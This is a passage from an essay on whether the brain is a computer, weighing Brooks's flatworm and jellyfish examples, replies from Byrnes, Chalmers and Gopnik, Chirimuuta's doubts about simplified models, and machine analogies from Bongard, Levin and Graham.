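The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who once directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thinks the success of computers has kept researchers from looking for other ideas. Brooks (2019), in *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, supports this with old experiments on small marine animals called polyclad flatworms. Their brains have about 2,000 neurons and connect to four nerve cords that run down the body. A worm without a brain can survive in water rich in food, though it feeds and walks badly and can't turn itself the right way up.

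Experimenters moved brains from one worm to another, and sometimes put them in the wrong way round. If they turned the brain by 90 degrees, the worm never recovered, because the cut ends of the nerve cords didn't line up. If they put it in backwards, the worm walked backwards for a while and then improved. They could also turn the brain upside down, with or without reversing it. Different behaviours came back at different speeds, and some never did. Brooks finds it hard to see this as computation. To him it looks more like the way an animal grows, with every part adapting to its neighbours, whereas the parts of a computer don't adapt.

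Brooks's other example is the jellyfish, which has to contract its whole body at once to swim. A signal from a central clock reaches some parts later than others. In some species the signal weakens as it travels, and the weaker it is, the faster the tissue responds. Suppose one part gets the signal after 10 milliseconds and waits 40 more, while a more distant part gets it after 30 and waits 20. Both contract at 50 milliseconds. Brooks thinks ideas about control and synchronisation describe this better than information processing does. An engineer could equally say that each part works out how long to wait, but that adds little to the description.

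Byrnes answers objections about noise and embodiment by saying that algorithms can include both, and he would give Brooks the same answer. He compares the brain's rewiring of itself to a program that changes its own variables. In February 2026 he added that he does accept "the brain is a computer" in a technical sense of "computer".

His answer works well for noise and for signals to and from the body. Whether it works for rewiring depends on how the rewiring happens. If the flatworms improved because they learned from their mistakes, an algorithm could explain it. In 2006 Josh Bongard and two colleagues built a four-legged robot that could lose part of a leg, work out its new shape from its own movements and find another way to walk. But the worms may have improved because cut nerve fibres grew back to suitable partners, which need not involve learning. In the 1940s Roger Sperry cut frogs'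 optic nerves and turned their eyes upside down. The fibres grew back to their old places in the brain, and the frogs struck downwards at flies above them and never learned to correct the mistake.

Calling the growth of fibres an algorithm too would stretch the word. By Byrnes's own test, that growth falls outside his claim about the brain, because a computer connected by radio can't grow a nerve fibre. Experimenters could try to separate the two explanations by preventing some worms from moving while they heal. If those worms walk just as well afterwards, practice didn't cure them.

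Chalmers, who was at Brooks's talk, called computation "a broad church" that had already grown to include parallel, quantum and continuous computing. He asked whether Brooks had described anything that neuroscientists couldn't handle with a different kind of algorithm. Brooks said there might be something that nobody had seen yet, and admitted that he had no good way to talk about adaptation. So Brooks doesn't yet have a theory that could replace the computer model. But if Chalmers will call whatever Brooks finds computation, no discovery could count against his view. Supporters of the computer model should specify in advance what rule a circuit follows when it changes, such as the temporal-difference formula for learning from reward.

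The psychologist Alison Gopnik gave a better defence on the same occasion. She said that psychologists use computational ideas because these ideas predict what a four-year-old will do, and that anyone who tried to make the same predictions by treating the child as an analog system would fail. Brooks agreed, and suggested that computation might be a good model of only some aspects of the mind.

### What a simplified model can show

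The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta accepts that computational models succeed, but argues that their success doesn't show that the brain is as simple or as orderly as the models. Neurons respond to drifting chemicals as well as to pulses, their connections keep changing, and other cells affect them. The models are simple and orderly because modellers leave most of this out, since they couldn't understand a model that included it all.

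In *Artifacts and levels of abstraction*, a paper in the collection by Matassi and colleagues, Chirimuuta questions the assumption that we can understand a brain level by level, as we can a computer. Programmers can ignore voltages because engineers have worked to make that safe. Nobody did this for brains, and a neuron's chemistry may affect its role in a circuit in ways that no circuit diagram includes.

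Even in computers the separation is imperfect. Brooks notes that a modern processor may have 180 instructions in progress at once, although the programmer imagines them running one after another. Engineers went to great lengths to maintain this fiction, and in 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a security flaw that arises from the difference between what the programmer imagines and what the processor does.

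A realist can answer that every scientific model leaves things out. Eratosthenes ignored mountains, and the cable equation ignores individual molecules in the membrane. If a model keeps working while the neglected details vary, that is evidence that they don't matter much for the question at hand. When Campbell and colleagues stimulated neurons in seven different patterns, a simple formula predicted most of the variation in dopamine release. The modellers' need for something they could understand is unlikely to be the whole explanation for that success.

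Chirimuuta could reply that laboratories make brains simpler too. When an animal does one task in a quiet box, the details a model leaves out have little chance to interfere. Researchers can test this disagreement by changing the temperature, the animal's hunger or the chemicals around its neurons and seeing whether the model still works. The roundworm supports Chirimuuta, because predictions from its wiring failed when signals bypassed the synapses. The fly's compass supports the realist, at least for that circuit, because its bump of activity behaves as expected both in darkness and when experimenters interfere with it. Neither result shows how much detail we can safely ignore in the rest of the brain.

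### Changing the machine instead of dropping it

Bongard and the biologist Michael Levin blame an outdated idea of machines for much of the trouble. In the title of their paper in the same collection, they say that living things are not "20th century" machines. According to Matassi and Martinez, they consider the usual definitions of words such as "robot", "program" and "software" inadequate. People used to distinguish machines from living things by saying that machines are designed in every part, behave predictably and can't repair themselves. None of this is true of all machines now. In 2020 Bongard, Levin and two colleagues described tiny machines made of frog skin and heart cells. A computer had evolved their shapes in simulation, and they could crawl across a dish and heal when cut. It isn't obvious whether to call them machines or organisms.

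This is a good answer to anyone who says brains can't be machines because machines are rigid. It also makes "the brain is a machine" easier to defend but less informative. And it gives the fad argument some support, because the comparison changes again as engineers build new machines. Bongard and Levin could respond that biologists learn something each time, since an engineer who has made a self-repairing machine knows at least one way self-repair can work.

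Another contributor to the collection, Daniel Graham, proposes the internet as a model of the brain. He is interested in how a network routes messages, a question left over from comparing the brain to a telephone exchange. Engineers have since found solutions that no exchange used. They divide a message into packets, let the packets take different routes, and have the receiver confirm that they arrived. Neuroscientists could look for something similar in brains. But routing rules are algorithms, so even if Graham found everything he was looking for, his proposal would extend the computer model rather than replace it.

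Damian Kelty-Stephen and colleagues (2022) organised a more deliberate search for a replacement. They asked eight groups of authors, including dynamicists and ecological psychologists, what the computer metaphor means, where it fails, what should replace it and what evidence supports the alternative. The groups broadly agreed that the metaphor is too restrictive, but they proposed a variety of replacements. Their disagreement is only a weak objection at this stage, since people looking for a new idea ought to try several. But a neuroscientist who gave up the computer model today would have to choose among many partial alternatives. The most successful of these, such as the equation for wagging fingers, cover a narrow range of behaviour. None has yet explained how a brain learns from reward or keeps track of direction without using something that a supporter of the computer model would call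 an algorithm.
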